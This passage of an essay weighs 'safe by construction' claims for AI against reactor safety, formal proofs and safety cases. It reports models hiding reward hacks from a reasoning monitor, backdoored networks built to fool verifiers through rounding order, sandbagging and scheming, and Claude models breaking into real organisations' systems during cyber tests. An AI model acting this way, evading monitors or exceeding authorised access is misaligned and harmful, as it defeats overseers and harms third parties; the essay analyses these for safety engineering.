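Advocates had already answered several such objections. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also say that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. Both replies are good, but the first works only if the modellers know what they are uncertain about, and the AVR's engineers did not know how much gas was bypassing the fuel.

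They also reply, less convincingly, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI system's knowledge of the world might also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

The most believable part of the programme is its small projects, because each has a short specification and needs only a small model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, so that an altered device can no longer pass as the original. Dalrymple and colleagues list other modest projects that could succeed even if the grand plan fails, such as DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens and chips that stop working after a set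 time.

### Is there a decay-heat law for AI?

The PBMR's designers could calculate a core's decay heat in advance, and the amount did not depend on what anyone wanted or decided after shutdown. It also limited the hazard itself to a figure in megawatts, so they could compare it with the heat the vessel could lose.

No comparable law limits the harm a learned system can do. The figure of 8 in the road-sign example is a mathematical limit, but it applies to scores, not injuries. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the size of a model, the amount of training and its average error. These help developers plan, but a safety argument must cover the worst case. A system with a tiny average error can still fail badly on a rare input.

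The nearest equivalent is a limit on what the system can reach. A program that cannot send anything over a network, spend more than $100 or run for longer than an hour can do less damage, whatever its weights contain. This resembles the small reactor in Kletz's nitroglycerine example. Commercial pressure can loosen such limits, just as it can push up the PBMR's power. Mulder could calculate how much hotter the fuel would get in an accident if the power were raised, but nobody can calculate how much more damage an AI system could do if it had access to a company's email. If people read the system's output, it can also influence them to do things it cannot do itself.

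The comparison with a reactor fails in other ways, some of which favour AI. Nobody knew where each pebble in the AVR was, but a developer knows every weight in a network exactly. A proof about software can therefore describe the actual program, rather than the idealised heap that a proof about a pebble bed has to describe. Developers can also run millions of tests in a day and copy a system perfectly, though every copy has the same flaws.

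The most important difference, and one that counts against AI, is that an AI system's safeguards must withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses, whereas a reactor's insulation only has to withstand the physical flow of heat. Training may have rewarded the AI system for finding ways around obstacles, and human attackers will certainly look for them. Reactor analysts can treat sabotage as a separate problem, but attempts resembling sabotage are a normal operating condition for an AI system that many people are trying to misuse. A weakness that random inputs would reveal once in a billion years may therefore turn up within a week.

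For these reasons, a gate is often a better parallel to the reactor's passive protection than the model is. The model is more like the core, since both are powerful, useful and hard to see into. Engineers can design a gate around a stated hazard, keep it simple and prove properties of it. The parallel is good when the harm is recognisable in the output itself, all output must pass through the gate, and a refusal leaves everything in a safe state. Proof checking meets these conditions almost perfectly. Screening DNA orders might meet them for known pathogens, but not for a dangerous sequence that biologists have never seen. A system that advises patients meets few of them, because the harm depends on the patient's body and refusing to answer can also be harmful. Its safety would depend mainly on the model, for which nobody yet has anything like the decay-heat law.

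## How human error and equipment faults undo AI safety arguments

A formal guarantee is a claim that a system has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. When harm happens anyway, the proof may be wrong, an assumption may be false (perhaps because somebody set up a machine incorrectly), or the property may be narrower than people thought. Developers often respond to a failure by pointing out, often correctly, that the narrow guarantee still held. But calling a system "safe by construction" is a promise that a harm won't occur, so it also covers mistakes by everyone who wrote the specification, trained the model, ran the proof, set up the surroundings or used the result.

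### Writing the specification

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three programs that computer scientists had proved correct. Each program lets several computers share data and keep it consistent even if some of them crash. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some bugs crashed servers, and others gave users wrong results.

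They found no mistakes in the protocols (the rules for exchanging messages), which the proofs mainly covered. Most of the bugs were where proved code met unproved code, such as the code that connects a program to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how this code would behave. A few bugs were in the specifications or in the tools that ran the proofs. One tool could report success after the proof software had crashed, which looks the same to a user as a real proof.

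In most of these cases, an assumption failed but the proved property held. Defenders of formal proof can also cite *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011), which reports more than 325 bugs that random testing exposed in compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved its core correct. Yang's team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in that core. This is strong evidence that proofs remove mistakes from the code they cover.

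It also gives reviewers a reason to concentrate on the border between verified and unverified code. Fonseca's team built a tool to test that border, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. People also need to check the specifications, as the audit of the CLEVER exercises showed.

### Training

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can use a monitor to check that reasoning for signs of cheating. A safety argument that relies on such a monitor assumes that a model that cheats will mention it in its reasoning.

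Google undermined that assumption in a small training run, separate from any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

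Suppose the model hacked 100 times in some batch of tasks at the start, and that the number of hacks grew in line with those features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it kept silent about | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would see a 10% improvement, although hacking had increased by a quarter and silent hacking had quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words would see a larger improvement.

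In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the scorer, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains why such penalties can backfire. Every monitor misses some cheating, and a penalty discourages only the cheating that the monitor catches. Training can therefore favour the cheating it misses, and a monitor that works well early in training may catch almost none of it by the end. Hu and Ward's team tried confining what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This also prevented hacks that the monitors had missed,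 but the team tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Google's defence is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it gave this run as an example of why. The penalty achieved its narrow aim, since the model wrote less about hacking, but the assumption that written reasoning is a reliable record failed. No formal property failed, because nobody had proved anything about the model. Developers may not know how far to trust that assumption when they release a model. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

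### Computing the proof

The road-sign guarantee, that a small enough change to a photograph cannot flip the answer, applies to arithmetic with unlimited precision. But a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation to fit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used these rounding errors to find cases in which two verifiers had given false guarantees.

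Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the order in which a computer adds numbers matters as well. Above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, a 32-bit number can represent only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Therefore:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums give 1. A single neural network unit that adds these three numbers therefore reveals what kind of arithmetic the computer uses or the order in which it adds.

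Szász and colleagues planted such units in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's accuracy on the test images was 98.11% under normal conditions but fell to 0.11% when a planted unit produced the trigger value. One version worked in 64-bit arithmetic and failed in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the common software library PyTorch, failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten.

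The team then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten setups, on 100 images. A verifier that accounted for every way of running the network would have certified none of the images.

| What triggers the planted fault | Set-ups that missed it | Where the fault appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | 10 of 10 | In the chosen precision, 32-bit or 64-bit |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | In 5 of 8 computing environments |
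| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | In 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | In none of 8 |

In the hardest version, the computer adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In that order, the total is 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. The fault never appeared in the team's tests, but nothing rules it out on another machine.

Szász and colleagues accept that the theorem held, since the verifiers correctly described the network in exact arithmetic. The false assumption was that the program people run computes the same thing. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still describe a network that nobody uses. Somebody also had to plant the faults, so the risk is probably small for a developer checking its own network, though Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering the operations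 was enough to produce wrong answers on some inputs. The risk is serious for a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

A verifier could catch these faults by leaving room for the worst possible rounding. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, a standard limit on the error is approximately:

error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

Here u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The hardest version adds 514 numbers whose absolute values sum to about 2²⁵, so the error could be as large as 513 × 2, or about 1,026. The true total is 512, so a verifier that allowed for this error would have to treat 0 as a possible total and reject the certificate. For 514 numbers with absolute values no larger than 1, the allowance is at most 0.016, which would rarely matter. But errors can grow from layer to layer, so a deep network might fail this check without being dangerous.

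Tighter limits are much harder to calculate. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can find the worst order of addition in every case. They expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer, preferably that it always adds in the same order. Someone then has to make sure those assumptions still hold whenever the company buys new processors or updates its software. *TAO* (2025) addresses the related problem of checking that somebody else's computer has run a network correctly. It accepts any result within an error range calculated for each operation, so different machines don't have to produce identical digits.

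### Configuring the surroundings

Anthropic relied on isolation from the internet when it tested how well its Claude models could attack computers. In these tests, built by an outside firm, Irregular, a model had to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the test machines had a live connection.

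Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed the access.

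That search missed some runs. In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, so this type of error had gone unnoticed for about six months. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

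In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. On that account, the models had done what the test asked, and the people who ran it had wrongly assumed the machines were isolated. Anthropic listed ordinary precautions that might have caught the mistake, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests.

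By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. Its investigators had resumed the recorded runs from earlier points after changing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. During the incident, it had taken the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged its surroundings. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. The company also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

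The AVR's staff made a similar mistake in 1978, when they misread the ammonium in the leaked water.

Other Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. In reruns with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

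Both the assumption and the behaviour therefore failed. Anthropic still has a good, narrower defence. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, and it had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with its released models. Later checks showed that the filters on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

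Better isolation would not have dealt with every case, however. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Backup protection can also fail along with the model. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

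Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

### Operating the finished product

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, so lawyers have an especially strong reason to want an AI tool that never invents anything. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, its main competitor, said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal documents. Both tools search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find.

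Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a team led from Stanford University, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 legal questions to the tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it cited a source that didn't support it:

| Tool | Answers containing a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
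| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

With 202 questions, chance could move the first figure by about 5 percentage points in either direction and the Westlaw figure by about 6. Neither margin is large enough to make the results consistent with a claim of zero. Practical Law's low figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

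Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study because it had tested Practical Law and not Westlaw, the company's main research product. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to Westlaw's tool. When they later got access and tested it, it did worse than Practical Law. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers actually ask. This is a fair point about the rates, since the Stanford team had deliberately included difficult questions, some based on false premises. But the company had not published its tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

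LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfect answers, only that its linked citations would lead to real documents. The study's findings could be almost entirely consistent with that promise, because a link can lead to a real judgment that says the opposite of what the tool claims, or one that a higher court has since overturned. This guarantee is useful and easy to enforce, because a simple program can check that a document exists. A lawyer also needs to know that the document supports the argument, which no equally simple program can check. The guarantee keeps lawyers who read every cited case from wasting time on invented ones, but it does little for those who take "hallucination-free" to mean that they don't need to read the cases.

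The percentages are dated, as the companies have since changed their products and the models behind them. Vals AI, a firm that tests AI products, compared several legal research tools in October 2025, but not those from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

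## What to require before an AI system is called safe by construction

After researchers found errors, LexisNexis could defend its "hallucination-free" claim by reading the term narrowly. To prevent developers from doing the same, anyone who calls an AI system safe by construction should first have to do eight things. Each responds to a failure that has already happened in a reactor or an AI system.

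1. Name the harm that the system cannot cause. The promise of "hallucination-free" citations ruled out invented documents, but not false statements about real ones.
2. Name whatever rules the harm out, and show that the safety argument depends on it. Visagie's calculation for the Th-100 reactor left out the self-cooling core that was supposed to make the reactor safe.
3. List every assumption and the people who could make it false. Anthropic and the firm that built its cyberattack tests both assumed that the test machines had no internet connection, and both were wrong.
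4. Measure the assumed quantities while the system is in use. The AVR's operators went fourteen years without measuring the temperature among the pebbles.
5. Count mistakes by the people who design, build, configure and maintain the system, as well as by its users. In the American nuclear incidents, hidden errors outnumbered active ones by four to one.
6. Keep other safeguards until the claim has a record that justifies removing them. The PBMR's designers left out a gas-tight containment because of fuel temperatures that nobody had measured in a PBMR.
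7. Let independent reviewers examine the claim and publish what they find. Lawyers learned how often their research tools went wrong because a university team tested them.
8. State when the claim lapses. The AVR's operators raised the gas temperature to 950°C without repeating the measurements they had made at 800°C. Retraining a model is a change of the same kind.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a summary of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, distinguishes the question "did I build the system right?" from the question "did I build the right system?" A formal proof can answer only the first.

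### Two promises about one assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The company could promise that the assistant "cannot harm users", or that it "cannot send mail to addresses outside an approved list".

The company can't meet even the first requirement for the broader promise. Harm to a user might mean bad medical advice, a leaked password, a missed deadline or a rude message to the user's boss. Nothing in the assistant's design rules out all of these. If careful training and testing make them rare, the company should say so and give the figures.

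For the narrower promise, the company can build a gate, a small program that holds the only password to the mail server. The assistant hands each message to the gate, which compares every recipient with the approved list and sends the message only if all of them are on it. If L is the list, the specification is:

for every message m that the gate sends, recipients(m) ⊆ L

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also in the set on the right. The proof methods that Anthropic and others used in 2026 could easily handle a program this small. The specification also doesn't mention the model, so even if an attacker hid instructions in an incoming email and took complete control of the assistant, the gate would still block emails to strangers.

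The proof depends on assumptions about everything around the gate:

| Assumption | Who could make it false | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is the only way to send mail | A developer who connects the assistant to a calendar, which mails out invitations | Compare the gate's records with the mail server's |
| The gate and the mail server read addresses in the same way | A supplier who updates the mail server | Test oddly written addresses after every update |
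| Approved addresses don't pass mail on | A colleague who forwards everything to a private account | Search for forwarding rules and large mailing groups |
| Only an administrator can change the list | An administrator who fills it from the user's contacts, which the assistant can edit | Record and review every change |

The length of the list matters too. Suppose each approved address has a 1% chance of forwarding mail outside the company, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n addresses does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 addresses and 87% for 200. The proof is the same for both lists, but the guarantee is worth much more to the user with the shorter one.

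By comparing the two sets of records every day, the company could find out that the claim is false before anyone comes to harm. A message that appears only in the mail server's records disproves the claim, even if the message was harmless. If the first 30,000 messages all match, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 bypass the gate in ordinary use. That figure doesn't cover people who are trying to get around the gate, so the company should also pay testers to attack the gate.

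The claim lapses when somebody updates the mail server, gives the assistant a new tool or changes how the list works. Retraining the model doesn't affect the claim, but a promise about the assistant's judgment would need new evidence after each retraining.

The company should print the limits of the promise beside it. The assistant cannot write to strangers, but it can still send an approved colleague something false, insulting or private. A promise with this limit attached is less attractive as advertising, but users could rely on it.

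### How a safety case works

Engineers in several dangerous industries already write arguments of this kind in a document called a *safety case*. A British defence standard, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted as its starting point in 2024, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It spread more widely after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

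Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain AISI's version of a safety case in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025). The writer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A *red team*, whose job is to find flaws in the case, then either returns it with objections or passes it to the person who decides whether to release the system. That person can also send it back.

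*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to build a safety argument, using an insulin pump as the example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer must first specify which pump this is, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means, which here is that the makers have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The writer then makes a separate claim about each of the three listed hazards (blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection) and keeps dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly.

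After every round of dividing, Hawkins has the writer look for reasons why the new claims might be false. Some challenges are *rebuttals*, which contradict a claim, such as a record of a failure that the case says cannot happen. For the mail assistant, a message that turned up at an unapproved address would be a rebuttal. Other challenges *undercut* the argument, which means that the claim may still be true but the evidence no longer supports it. The test results would be undercut if testers turned out to have used an old version of the mail server.

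Safety engineers call such doubts *defeaters* and record them in the safety case itself. The writer has to answer each one, or someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk has to do so openly. When a safety case claims that something "cannot" happen, this record is its most useful part, because it shows which exceptions the writer thought of. The PBMR company's safety sheet had no such record.

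Hawkins also keeps the argument about the hazards separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the staff who ran the tests. Writers who mix the two tend to produce long, rambling safety cases in which the main argument is hard to find.

### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for a claim much broader than the one about mail. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own, a behaviour that researchers call *scheming*. Let H stand for such harm, S for stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and A for a basic awareness of its own situation. The argument then runs:

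1. H requires both S and A.
2. Tests indicate that the model lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is as well supported as the first two steps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined both steps in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in all. They praised it for being unusually explicit but found serious gaps.

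The reviewers' best objection is to the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do such harm. The reviewers pointed to two cases of enormous damage done without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

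DeepMind couldn't fully rescue its argument by replying that these were accidents and that its case concerns deliberate harm. If a careless change can get past a company's checks, a hostile change that looks equally routine might too, and disguising it might take much less than a master spy's stealth.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model was trying its best. Deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities is called *sandbagging*, and it is a particular problem for any argument that a model is safe because it lacks those abilities.

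Several gaps were simpler. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that come with it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not specified what change in the model's behaviour would invalidate the case, although it was working to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacked.

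The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standard for a release, though it was unclear whether anyone had used it to decide on a release or whether it was only a research exercise. They could review it only because DeepMind had published it, and they worried that their criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to make robust arguments that the most advanced AI systems are safe, and that "full and correct" safety cases were therefore not yet possible. The review supports them on broad claims. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, is more optimistic in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a collection of expert opinions. Clymer thinks that developers could already write comprehensive cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. Even so, Clymer doesn't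 expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years.

### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft was safe according to its safety case.

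Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, described the Nimrod safety case to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to write it and charged several hundred thousand pounds, but left 40% of the risks unresolved or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Hardly anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods knew the document existed, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

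Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety". Writers of safety cases set out to argue that a machine was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so their cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe and overlook the rest. It is an obvious risk for a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it.

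Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the same criticism for years. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, she suggested in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases may do harm even if one ignores their cost. In a 2014 email with the subject line *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued for a required process instead. Engineers who must follow fixed steps do not choose which information to show the regulator, so they have less chance to leave out bad news.

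Other engineers on the mailing list were unconvinced. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems and saw no systematic bias in either.

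These replies suggest that safety cases may be no worse than the alternative, but not that they are free of bias. The second reply is also one person's impression of respected colleagues, and bias is hard to spot in people one respects. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of such bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli and colleagues defend the method against other complaints but accept that the complaint about bias is credible.

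Leveson's remedy would be hard to apply in full to learned systems, because someone must already know which steps make the product safe before a process can be required. Regulators could still use part of it by setting some of the tests in advance and making the developer write down then which results would stop a release. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same collection of opinions as Clymer, worries about tests that would count in favour of safety if they went well but would change nobody's plans if they went badly. A written commitment to stop would at least expose such tests.

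Greenblatt also thinks that arguing for safety puts researchers in the wrong frame of mind, and would prefer reports that simply describe the risks. Haddon-Cave similarly recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues say that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases. The name probably matters less than whether somebody competent gets paid to find the danger. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and the inquiry found that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

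### Writing the case too late

Bias is worse when the writer starts the safety case after the product is finished, because any serious objection then threatens the launch. Feakins and colleagues, safety specialists at the University of York, argue that most AI developers and researchers have used safety cases this way. Developers typically justify a release on the grounds that testers found nothing terrible. In other industries, engineers begin the case with the design and maintain it until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

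They want AI developers to follow the usual order of risk management. A developer should eliminate a hazard if possible, reduce it if not, and then name a person who accepts the remaining risk. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would start with what the model learns from its training data, then train it to refuse dangerous requests, then add further protection because that training is imperfect. This is close to Kletz's order of remedies for chemical plants.

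This approach should suit a real claim of safety by construction, because such a claim is about how people built the system. The developer of the mail assistant would have to decide at the start that only the gate gets the password. If the developer wrote its case after launch, it might find that six other programs also had the password.

A safety case can also be well written without anyone understanding it. Haddon-Cave saw this with outside consultants, and AI makes it easier, since a model can produce a fluent safety case in minutes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a second paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), proposes that whoever approves a system should have to show that they understand the safety argument. They would explain it, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise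 it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The proposal is sensible but unproven, because the team has designed such tests but not tried them on anybody.

The same paper describes a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its software. The manufacturer needs a safety case for the model it is buying, much as an aircraft maker needs one for an engine, but AI developers don't currently supply safety cases to customers. This is another reason to prefer gates. The company selling the mail assistant can support its narrow promise without knowing how its supplier trained the model, but it could hardly support the broad promise without that knowledge.

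### Who has to prove it

Developers know far more about their systems than regulators or customers do, so it makes sense for them to carry the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for high-risk AI. A regulator would set a limit for each type of risk, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below the limit. The absence of any known disaster would not be enough.

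Their example limits are one in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons or for AI systems escaping human control, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these figures only as illustrations and don't say what period they cover, which makes a large difference. If ten developers each ran a one in 100,000 risk every year for ten years, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. A regulator would need to say whether a limit applies to a year, a model or a whole industry.

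Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. For the internal workings, they suggest a test in which researchers train two models to behave identically on a set of inputs, but one will ignore its instructions if it concludes that nobody is monitoring it. The developer then has to tell which is which by examining the models' internal workings. A developer who failed could hardly claim to understand its own model. In 2024 they thought that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

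Requiring proof of safety helps only to the extent that reviewers can judge the proof. The flawed-argument formula needs a figure for the chance that the argument is sound, and safety engineers have proposed several ways to calculate one. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. It noted that inventors of such methods usually present one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that states a precise level of confidence, and a list of the case's weakest points would help them more.

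Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have done so. These policies describe what a company intends to do about its models in general. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a safety case assesses one particular system, and that a company could use one to show it has kept to its policy. A policy on its own therefore can't support a claim that a particular product is safe by construction.

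### What the requirements would cost

Four person-months for one round of review costs little compared with training a leading model, but it is a long time in this industry, and the reviewers expected developers to want something quicker. Preparing a full case costs more than reviewing it. Clymer notes that cases in the nuclear industry can run to hundreds of pages and go through a very slow process. The benefits are also uncertain. Engineers who use safety cases mostly think they work, but there is little direct evidence, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare.

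The cost of the eight requirements matters most if it falls on the wrong companies. The requirements apply only to those who say "safe by construction", so a rival could avoid them by not making the claim. The company with the mail gate would have to pay for proofs, tests and reviewers, while a competitor whose assistant can write to anybody would pay nothing. That would discourage the kind of design that deserves encouragement.

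Wasil's approach removes part of this problem, because a developer of a dangerous system would have to prove its safety however it advertised the system. For ordinary products, the amount of work should depend on the harm at stake. Haddon-Cave wanted cases to be "succinct" and "proportionate", and the case for the mail gate might fit on three or four pages: the claim, the four assumptions, the proof, the test results and the conditions under which it lapses. Developers who don't have the resources for even that could make a comparison instead, such as "safer than an assistant without a gate", which is true, useful and easy to support. Kletz did this when he called reactors like the PBMR inherently safer but refused to call them inherently safe.

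The requirement to keep other safeguards needs the most care. Eskom chose the pebble bed partly because it expected to save money on emergency plans and backup systems, and a designer who can never save anything by removing a hazard has less reason to remove it. A clean record can't justify removing a safeguard against very rare disasters, but it can justify removing one against common and minor failures if that safeguard protects only against the harm that the new design rules out. Once the gate's records had matched the mail server's for long enough, and testers had failed to get round the gate, the company could stop asking users to confirm every recipient, though it would still have to ask them to check what the message says.
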